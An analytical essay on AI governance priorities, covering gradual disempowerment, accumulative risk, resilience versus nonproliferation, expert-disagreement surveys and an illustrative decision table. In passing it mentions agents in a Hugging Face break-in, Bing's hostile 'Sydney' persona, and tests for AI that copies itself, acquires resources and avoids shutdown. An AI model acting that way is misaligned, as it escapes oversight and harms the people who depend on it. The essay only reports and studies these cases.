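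Such a decade would bring a series of what they call *grand challenges*, among them new weapons of mass destruction, the concentration of power, the rights of digital minds and claims on resources in space. People could safely leave some of these challenges to a superintelligent adviser, but there are five reasons to work on a given problem earlier. It may arise before such an adviser exists. The chance to solve it may pass before then. Early decisions may set precedents that later ones follow. The solution may take a long time to put in place, however good the advice. And people may find it easier to agree while nobody knows who will end up with the advantage. The table applies these reasons to two of the challenges, engineered pathogens and property in space.

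| Reason not to wait | Engineered pathogens | Property in space |
|---|---|---|
| The problem arises early | Yes. Designing a virus may take much less than superintelligence | Probably not. Large-scale mining needs an industry that doesn't exist |
| The window closes early | Partly. Nobody can recall a published design | Yes, if the first to arrive can keep others out |
| Precedents matter | A little | A great deal. Later claims will cite the first ones |
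| Solutions take time | Yes. Factories have to make masks, filters and vaccines | Yes. Treaties take years |
| Agreement is easier before anyone has won | Hardly. Nearly every government wants protection already | Yes, and this is the strongest reason |

A superintelligence in 2032 could design a better filter for a hospital's air supply, but it couldn't have installed one two years earlier. Pathogens are therefore urgent in the ordinary sense, because they could cause harm before a superintelligence exists to help. Space governance looks like a topic for a later century, and if this were the only reason for urgency, it could wait until then.

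The last reason is what changes the answer, and a small calculation shows how. Three countries might each end up controlling everything in space, or they could agree now to split it equally. Suppose that each country values a share s at √s, so that the first part of a share is worth more to it than the last. An equal split is then worth √(1/3), or about 0.58, to each. A country that expects to win the whole with probability p, and otherwise gets nothing, values the contest at

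p × √1 + (1 − p) × √0 = p

With equal odds, each country's chance of winning, p, is 0.33, and every country prefers to sign. Once the winner is known, p is 1 for that country and it has no reason to sign. But a country will refuse as soon as it thinks its chance is above 58 per cent, so overconfidence can end the opportunity for an agreement well before anyone wins. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars countries from claiming the Moon, came two years before the first landing, when neither superpower could be sure of getting there first. The treaty leaves unclear whether a company may own what it digs up, and the United States passed a law in 2015 that allows its citizens to do so.

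The same calculation applies to agreements on sharing power after AGI, which MacAskill and Moorhouse list among the measures feasible only before AGI arrives. Here the uncertainty is already shrinking, because a few companies in one or two countries are well ahead.

It is unclear how much of this work would last, because people in 2026 know little about mining asteroids or the inner lives of machines. A rule written in ignorance might set a bad precedent, which is Ord's problem of nearsightedness again. As a partial solution, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest getting AI's help with a challenge sooner, improving that help, or giving more people access to it, instead of solving the challenge early. A government could start by removing rules that make it needlessly difficult for its officials to use advanced AI. The hopeful case still depends on alignment, which MIRI thinks nobody can achieve,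 because all of this is worth doing only if the AI is aligned.

### Should governance come before alignment?

Some people who want AI paused go further and say that governance should come before alignment in general. They say the emphasis on alignment dates from a time when governments showed no interest and a small group of researchers hoped to solve the problem themselves, perhaps by building an aligned system that would then stop everyone else. They consider that plan undemocratic even if it could have worked. Since then, they argue, alignment has proved harder than expected, AGI has come closer, and voters and politicians have begun to worry. They conclude that governments can now prevent the danger directly, which would give alignment researchers more time.

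One reply disputes the premise, arguing that alignment has turned out easier than people feared in 2015. Older writings led people to expect that any system able to reason, plan and understand shutdown would resist it. Language models came to do all three, and most of them did as they were asked. The Hugging Face break-in weakened this reply, but ordinary users still mostly get what they ask for, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour either side.

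The kind of governance needed depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is very hard, the most valuable institutions are those that can delay a system until somebody understands it, such as an inspectorate with the power to stop a training run. If it is easy, a delay mostly postpones the benefits, and governments should concentrate on terrorists, would-be dictators and AI that makes a major war more likely.

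Some measures would reduce one of these dangers but make another worse. A treaty could move all frontier training to a single guarded site, where inspectors could stop it within minutes. But whoever commanded the guards would then have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse would rather spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and Kokotajlo's plan lets several companies keep up with one another for a similar reason. Having more sites leaves a coup plotter with more rivals to overcome, but it also gives thieves more places to steal the AI from.

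## What follows if AI is weaker, slower or more widely spread

Spreading AI across many companies and countries makes it harder for one system or person to overpower everyone else. If AI also turns out weaker than Bostrom and Christiano expect, or takes decades to change how people work, a takeover may never become possible. Much of the case for early work would still hold, but the work would be different.

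### Three pictures of advanced AI

In 2020 Allan Dafoe, then an AI governance researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished three perspectives on advanced AI. People worried about existential risk tended to favour one of them, and he thought the other two deserved more attention.

| Perspective | What advanced AI looks like | Risks it brings into view |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One or a few agents far more able than people | Loss of control to a misaligned system, and a careless race to build one |
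| Ecology | Many systems, some like agents and others like services or companies | Machines displacing people economically, and competition wearing away whatever doesn't help anyone compete |
| General-purpose technology | A tool that spreads through the economy, as steam power and electricity did | Inequality, cheap surveillance and repression, shifts in military power, nuclear instability |

Most discussions of AI risk focus on people who misuse a system or fail to prevent an accident. Dafoe adds *structural* risks, for which it is hard to blame anyone. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and no engineer could have prevented them by being more careful. AI could create a structural risk by weakening nuclear deterrence. A country that can hide its missile submarines has little reason to fire first, because it could still retaliate after an attack.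 If AI could find the submarines by analysing undersea sensor data, that country might fear losing them and be tempted to launch early in a crisis. This could happen even if the AI had only that narrow skill and was perfectly aligned.

Someone who expects superintelligence soon should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. On the other two perspectives, the danger is spread over many scenarios, which makes it hard to know what to prepare. Dafoe predicts that any blueprint for the international control of AI drafted many years ahead will almost certainly fail. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and so helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would have to control them. But the attempt at control in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few Americans. Dafoe guesses that about 80 per cent of the value of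 AI governance research comes from something other than its findings, largely from producing people with the knowledge and standing to act when the time comes. Training such people takes years, so it can be urgent even when it is too early to draft a treaty.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system seeks power and there is no sudden jump in AI ability. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well at present, partly because people steer them by voting, buying and striking. The more important reason is that they cannot function without people, and AI could remove that dependence.

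In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour and about 70 per cent is consumer spending. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. But a company that can copy an AI worker and run it day and night has good reason to stop hiring people. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace. Income then flows to the owners of the AI systems, and the systems make more of the decisions about what to buy and where to invest.

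Harmful ideas have been held in check by their dependence on people to spread them. A cult that ruins its members' lives, for example, tends to lose them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly consume cultural content, an idea can spread because it suits those systems, even if it harms people. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early case in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in training data. Later models from other companies would adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

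Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, so they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. AI could put every government in that position, even while its people were getting richer. The table shows an imaginary country that taxes all income at 30 per cent.

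| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 90 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 300 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 9% |

Wages have risen by half, so most people may feel better off. But a general strike that once threatened at least 60 per cent of the government's revenue might now threaten only 9 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even as measured economic output grows rapidly.

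A healthy state could support everyone who has lost their wages, but they would then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Repairing the economic damage this way would weaken the political system. Alignment in the ordinary sense doesn't solve this, since every AI system involved might be doing exactly what its owner asked.

The disempowerment argument assumes that AI becomes more competitive than people in almost every role. AI would need breadth and low cost more than brilliance, because a company may prefer a mediocre worker at a hundredth of the wage. Full disempowerment requires machines that do physical work, such as nursing the sick, more cheaply than people do, whereas the system Carlsmith describes could be dangerous without being able to fold a shirt. Political disempowerment requires less, because a government could stop depending on its citizens once machines supplied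 most of its revenue and staffed its security forces, even if millions of people still worked as nurses.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and labourers wrecked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 to demand protection from AI. The professionals AI now threatens may be better at organising than the weavers were. Jedlička expects conflict between people who live off the AI industry and people it has displaced, with different results in Europe, China and America. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could by itself start this conflict.

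This is a fair criticism of any forecast of a smooth decline, and American polls in 2026 support it, with large majorities saying they want safety rules. But resistance can fail, as it did when Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812 and the looms stayed in use. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection, arguing that companies and countries that hold back will lose ground to those that don't, and that AI could help a government foresee and stop a revolt.

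Resistance is therefore more likely to work early. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) concludes that institutions can protect people by making conflict costly for AI only while that cost stays large relative to what the AI can produce. Suppose strikes, lawsuits and boycotts can cost AI-run companies 10 units a year. If the companies produce 20 units, they have a strong reason to bargain, but if they produce 2,000, they would lose only 0.5% of their output and can ignore the threat. Laws that still bound the companies after people had lost this leverage would help, but their effect would depend on who enforced them. Control over chips and data centres should give people leverage for longer, because switching off a data centre stops everything it produces, however much that is.

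People thus have limited time to guard against gradual disempowerment even if nothing dramatic happens, because they can most easily win protection for their influence while the economy still needs them. It also matters what they protect. Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), depending on AI amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to get their influence back. A ministry that lets AI draft its rules but keeps officials who could take over again has given up much less than one that has dismissed them.

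Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue to support human participation, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that forgo the benefits may fall behind, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. They also want to measure the process, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. That work is urgent because if nobody records these things in 2026, people in 2036 won't be able to tell how much AI's role has grown.

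### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes the single decisive catastrophe that many writers picture from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't reverse. Her scenario combines harms that people usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy: manipulation, attacks on computers and health, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

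Harms that a country could survive one at a time might destroy it if they came close together. Suppose essential services fail once damage reaches 100 units, each shock does 20 units of damage, and the country repairs 5 units a month. If the shocks come six months apart, the country recovers fully before each new one. If they come two months apart, it repairs only 10 units between shocks, and the ninth shock brings the total to 100, sixteen months after the first. If the country could repair 10 units a month, it would recover fully between shocks even at two-month intervals.

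This path needs the least capable AI, since existing systems can already clone voices, find software flaws and monitor crowds. Its weak point is the claim that the collapse would be irreversible. Germany and Japan recovered within a generation from damage far worse than anything AI has done, although they had outside help, and a worldwide collapse would leave no one outside it to help. It is also unclear whether harms as different as fraud and unemployment add up. Narayanan and Kapoor share much of Kasirzadeh's focus but think such risks are unlikely to be existential, though still extremely serious. They also note that her account relies largely on attackers, whereas they worry about capitalism on its present course.

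### Resilience or restriction

In the example, faster repair was enough to prevent the collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy on the same idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call it *resilience*, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. The main alternative is *nonproliferation*, which uses licences, export controls or bans on releasing models for anyone to download to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

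They give the example of a fraudster who uses AI to email a company's staff. The model can't tell whether a persuasive email is meant for fraud or marketing, so to refuse to help with fraud, it would also have to refuse a lot of honest work. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Similarly, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders whether or not the customer got the idea from AI.

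Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and would do harm. The knowledge needed to build good models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to stop others from building them. If only a few companies could build models, everyone would rely on the same ones, and a single flaw would expose every user, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Concentration would also worsen the dangers Narayanan and Kapoor take most seriously, those from people and companies using AI to advance their own interests.

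They sort measures for resilience into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research, transparency rules and technical expertise in government;
- direct defences, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and AI tools for defenders;
- spreading AI and its regulation more widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

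The first three should help however AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they would still pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. They would need a way to tell when to do so, which is one reason they make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They reject estimates of the probability of catastrophe as a guide because there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on. Instead, they want governments to collect evidence on how people use AI and where it fails, and to fund research on how criminals actually use it, about which surprisingly little is known.

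In May 2026 they defended this policy against the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but wanted "extraordinary" government action on safety. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists three marks of such action: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later relented, and encryption now protects online banking.

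The economy may take decades to absorb AI, but even on this view an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using it. The case for calm therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years. Anyone could download them, and for a while teenagers could bring down major websites, but defenders gained more in the end. However, finding a flaw is only part of an attack. OpenAI's "critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra in September covers exploiting flaws as well, so the comparison is less reassuring than it was in May.

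Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most. If hospitals need two years to secure their computers, a three-month delay helps only those that are nearly finished, so the work on resilience has to start long before the ability arrives. Governments have mostly not started it, and it requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this difficulty, which is a serious practical weakness in the policy.

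*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their premise but argues that their policy may be right for the opposite reason. If AI is exceptionally dangerous, it is especially risky for defenders to slow down while attackers speed up.

### How long the normal view holds

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed how they describe the limits of their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they claimed that it would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, in testing, law and the habits of organisations, and better design cannot remove them. They also warned that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale than slightly wrong".

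By July 2026 Narayanan had added a condition to the framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture to AI researchers in Seoul, he called it correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't "losing sleep over it", and he denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

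He is probably right about jobs, but the condition matters more for safety. If the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic became self-sustaining, the fourth group of measures would need to be reconsidered first, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### How fast AI is spreading

Narayanan divides the path from discovery to economic change into four stages: better models, useful products, early adoption, and adaptation, in which whole organisations change how they work. Adaptation takes decades. Factory owners, for example, first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. They took about 40 years to learn to rearrange their factories around the assembly line, with new training and labour laws.

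Caution slows the adoption of AI further where mistakes can do serious harm. The company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant the doctor already suspected sepsis. After a failure like that, a hospital has good reason to test the next program slowly.

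The 2026 figures partly support this picture. The share of American companies using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures cited in August by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. If the share keeps growing by half a point a month, half of companies will use AI in a little under five years, or in about three and a half if adoption follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. Either pace would be slower than the progress of the models but faster than the spread of electricity. The Census figures don't measure how far companies have adapted, since a company with one employee who uses a chatbot may count as much as one that has rebuilt itself around AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

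Software is a harder test, because programmers took up AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads had not risen to match. Narayanan's stages predict such a gap. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. The figures could miss some of the benefit, however. Narayanan speculates that AI will lead teams to write software for their own use, which would not show up in releases or downloads.

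Thompson's evidence for slow change was that in 2026 American growth was ordinary, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. We can't tell from this which theory is right, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages also rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

The adoption figures are even weaker evidence about the discontinuity on which Narayanan's view now depends. Recursive self-improvement requires only that a few AI companies adopt AI for their own research, whether or not farms, hospitals or law firms adopt it. Those AI companies have been the quickest adopters of all.

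### The charge of distraction

If AI is a normal technology, politicians who focus on superintelligence may neglect discrimination, lost jobs and surveillance. O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued this in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His best example was the set of voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies that year. They applied only to models more powerful than any that existed, so they committed the companies to little on the products they were already selling. He also feared that treating AI as a matter of national security would move decisions into forums that exclude civil rights groups and poorer countries.

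Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all, they showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic threats made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater worry throughout.

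The experiments are good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide. But they measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. They also didn't test O'Shaughnessy's main claim, which concerns governments. Committees have limited time for hearings, so they can't address several concerns at once as easily as citizens can worry about them, and a company that would rather discuss future models can influence which hearings are held.

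Some AI policies divert more attention from present harms than others. Kasirzadeh treats manipulation and surveillance as early stages of an existential risk, so work on them addresses both present harms and existential risk. A rule requiring companies to report serious failures also helps with both. The charge of distraction is strongest against measures that would help only if superintelligence arrives, such as the licences that Sam Altman proposed to Congress in 2023, which he said were not meant for "what these models are capable of today".

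## Setting priorities when AGI's abilities are uncertain

Requiring a licence for models more capable than any in existence would be very valuable if superintelligence is coming but of little use otherwise, and governments have to decide on such measures before they know. Surveys suggest that experts disagree about AI risk partly for reasons other than their assumptions about AI's abilities, so better evidence about those abilities would settle only part of the argument. This weakens the case for waiting for that evidence.

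### Do capability premises explain the disagreement?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Nine of the eleven "skeptics" were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting world events. For eight weeks the participants read each other's arguments, debated online and met in moderated video calls.

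The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined strictly as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent among concerned participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among skeptics. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they moved so little.

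| Question | Concerned (median) | Skeptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100? | 88% | 90% |
| When will AI displace humans as the main force deciding what happens? | 2045 | 2450 |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100? | 32% | 1% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 20% | 0.12% |
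| Will AI do severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years? | 40% | 30% |

Both groups strongly expected something like AGI this century, so they accepted the first step of the argument for urgency, at least for a modest level of ability. They disagreed about what such a system could go on to do. Rosenberg and colleagues traced the disagreement to four expectations: how long AI will take to far exceed people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Only the first and third are assumptions about AI's capabilities, although society has less chance to respond if those capabilities grow quickly.

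The participants also looked for *cruxes*, events before 2030 that would change their estimates most. The crux that would bring the two groups' estimates closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The concerned group gave this a 25 per cent chance and the skeptics 1 per cent. Such a finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent and leave the concerned group's at about 25 per cent. On average, learning whether this had happened would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups' estimates of catastrophe.

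No test could be expected to do much better, because a consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible future estimates. If a skeptic now says 0.1 per cent and p is the chance that evidence will push them to 1 per cent, then

p × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so p ≤ 10%

The skeptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was one, though it doesn't clearly answer the METR question, since OpenAI could still contain the agents. By contrast, faster American economic growth before 2030 would not have changed the median member's view in either group, so today's ordinary growth figures shouldn't reassure anyone much.

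Some of the disagreement between the skeptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* went beyond AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to arguments with many steps. In a discussion of the report, one commenter suggested that people who predict a break with precedent have to rely on such arguments because precedent doesn't support them. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them. Both are probably right, so evidence about the individual steps would be useful.

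The institute had picked people because they disagreed, so its results don't show how common either view is. Field (2025) surveyed a wider group of 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, so that everyone would picture roughly the same system. The experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

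| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

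Field found two clusters of beliefs, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Safety researchers and academics seem to disagree more about AGI's abilities than about its motives. Their average answers differ by 1.6 points on the off switch and 1.3 on whether AGI is too distant to worry about, but only 0.4 on self-preservation. However, nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not reply. Only about one respondent in eleven was a safety researcher, and most of these came from the fellowship programme where he did the study.

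Field suspects that much skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Of the experts who knew the term *scalable oversight* (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the worry may have come first. Field also had the experts read short passages about AI, including warnings by prominent authors, and their views barely changed. The skeptics in the institute's project also remained skeptical after learning the arguments. These results suggest that more reading wouldn't end the dispute.

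*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) tests more directly how much assumptions about AI's capabilities matter, because the same experts considered different levels of ability. In a survey from May and June, the institute's large expert panel estimated the chance, under different scenarios, that AI would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

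| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Accepting the premise about AI's abilities in 2030 multiplies the estimated risk this century by about five and the risk before 2030 by about twelve, so it affects urgency even more than importance. But the concerned participants in 2023 gave a probability of catastrophe about 170 times as high as the skeptics did. The surveys asked about different disasters, so these ratios are only roughly comparable. Even so, people who agreed about AI's abilities in 2030 would apparently still disagree widely about whether those abilities could overpower people, what goals the systems would have and how society would respond.

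Forecasts would remain uncertain even if all the experts agreed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts. The rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

### An illustrative decision table

Someone who is unsure how capable AI will become, and how quickly, can still ask how much each kind of work would achieve in each case. This example considers three states. In the *overpowering and fast* state, AI becomes able to overpower human institutions within a few years. In the *strong and gradual* state, it comes to outperform people at most things over a longer period. In the third state, it is a normal technology. The entries show the value, on an arbitrary scale, of the next unit of effort, such as another million dollars. The numbers are invented.

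| Next unit of effort goes to | Overpowering and fast | Strong and gradual | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Slowing development | 10 | 3 | −4 |
| Resilience | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Slowing AI development is most valuable when no other safeguard would be ready in time, and harmful when it mainly delays benefits. Building resilience helps little against a system that can overpower everyone, but it helps a lot against fraud and hacking. Alignment research adds little if AI is a normal technology, because companies would do much of it anyway to satisfy their customers.

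To get the expected value of an option, one multiplies each entry by the probability of its state and adds the results. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, alignment is worth

0.2 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.4

| Probabilities (overpowering / strong / normal) | Alignment | Slowing | Resilience | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 4.6 | Resilience |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 3.2 | Alignment |
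| 0.8 / 0.15 / 0.05 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 1.85 | Slowing |
| 0.11 / 0.24 / 0.65 | 3.0 | −0.8 | 5.2 | Resilience |

The probabilities in the last row come from the expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On average, the experts gave an 11 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as the rise of humans, and a 24 per cent chance that it would matter as much as agriculture. The remaining 65 per cent went to the level of electricity or below. Treating these levels as the three states is crude, since a technology can transform the world without overpowering anyone. Still, someone who accepts the experts' average forecast and the invented values should put the next million into resilience.

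The best of the three choices depends less on the probabilities than the debate would suggest. If the overpowering state has probability p and the other two states are equally likely, resilience is best when p is below about 22 per cent, alignment is best from there to about 67 per cent, and slowing is best above that. Two people who put p at 30 and 60 per cent should therefore both fund alignment, even though they disagree about the risk. At 20 and 25 per cent, one should fund resilience and the other alignment, but neither would lose much by accepting the other's choice.

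People who refuse to assign probabilities could instead compare how far each choice might fall short of the best choice for the state that turns out to be real. The shortfall is at most 9 points for resilience (10 minus 1, if AI is overpowering), 10 for slowing (6 minus −4, if AI is normal), and 5 for alignment. A cautious rule is to pick the choice with the smallest maximum shortfall, which here is alignment.

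The table also shows the value of learning the true state before choosing. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, someone who did so could expect 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.8, compared with 4.6 for the best choice made without that knowledge. Perfect information would therefore raise the expected value of the same money by almost half. Real tests reveal much less, but spending on them may still be worth more than buying another unit of any of the three options.

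### What the table leaves out

People disagree about the values as well as the probabilities. Someone who thinks governments will never agree on a slowdown would replace the 10 with something near zero, and would then choose alignment even if they were sure that AI would be overpowering. The options also affect one another. A slowdown makes alignment research more valuable by giving it time to finish, and releasing models openly to build resilience makes a later slowdown harder. The table also doesn't account for who does the work. A virologist who could improve a country's defences against pandemics may be useless at alignment, even if alignment has the highest expected value in the table.

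The entries apply only to the next unit of effort. As more people work on a problem, the easy gains run out and another problem becomes the better choice. In the second row, alignment scores less than a point higher than slowing, so a modest amount of new money for alignment could put slowing ahead. A society should therefore divide its effort among several kinds of work, even if each small donor does best by giving everything to one.

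Diminishing returns also affect which dates to prepare for. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that, other things being equal, we should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early, partly because more people will work on the later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 3 years and an 80 per cent chance of arriving in 15. By the earlier date researchers will have done 3 units of work, and by the later one 60, because their field keeps growing. If each doubling of the total work brings the same benefit, the value of an extra unit is proportional to the probability divided by the total:

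arrival in 3 years: 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.067

arrival in 15 years: 0.8 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.013

Extra work for the early date is worth five times as much as extra work for the later date, even though the early date is only a quarter as likely. This assumes that the work can be finished in three years. A ten-year research programme would be worth nothing if AGI arrived at the early date.

The best time to do a piece of work depends on what kind of work it is. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord discusses nearsightedness, growth and serial depth, which argue for and against starting early. He also considers *self-improvement*, by which he means people building skills and other lasting abilities, not AI improving itself. A programme to train researchers can be useful if AGI is fifteen years away, but if it is three years away, most of the trainees will finish too late to do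 much.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for how people divide the work among themselves than for what any one of them does. Some can prepare for 2029 while others prepare for 2045. In July 2026, he told Wiblin (2026) that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

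### Measures that suit several premises

Some measures are worth taking whichever premise is right. In 2025 Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027* joined Narayanan and Kapoor to look for them. Two of the five had looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a workshop that July and were surprised to find none. The group's essay in Asterisk lists eleven points of agreement.

Both sides can agree because they accept the same conditional claims. Kokotajlo's side grants that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, nothing about it would be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it that soon, because they think such a system could develop only through a long feedback loop with the real world, not in a laboratory.

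All five therefore want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand AI. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and would keep today's AI from controlling nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They welcome the spread of useful AI through the economy, but think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and want governments to watch for one.

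Measures like these may be nobody's first choice. If one were worth 4, 5 and 4 in the three states of the decision table, it would not beat the best option in any state, but it would never be the worst. Its main advantage is that people with opposite premises can support it.

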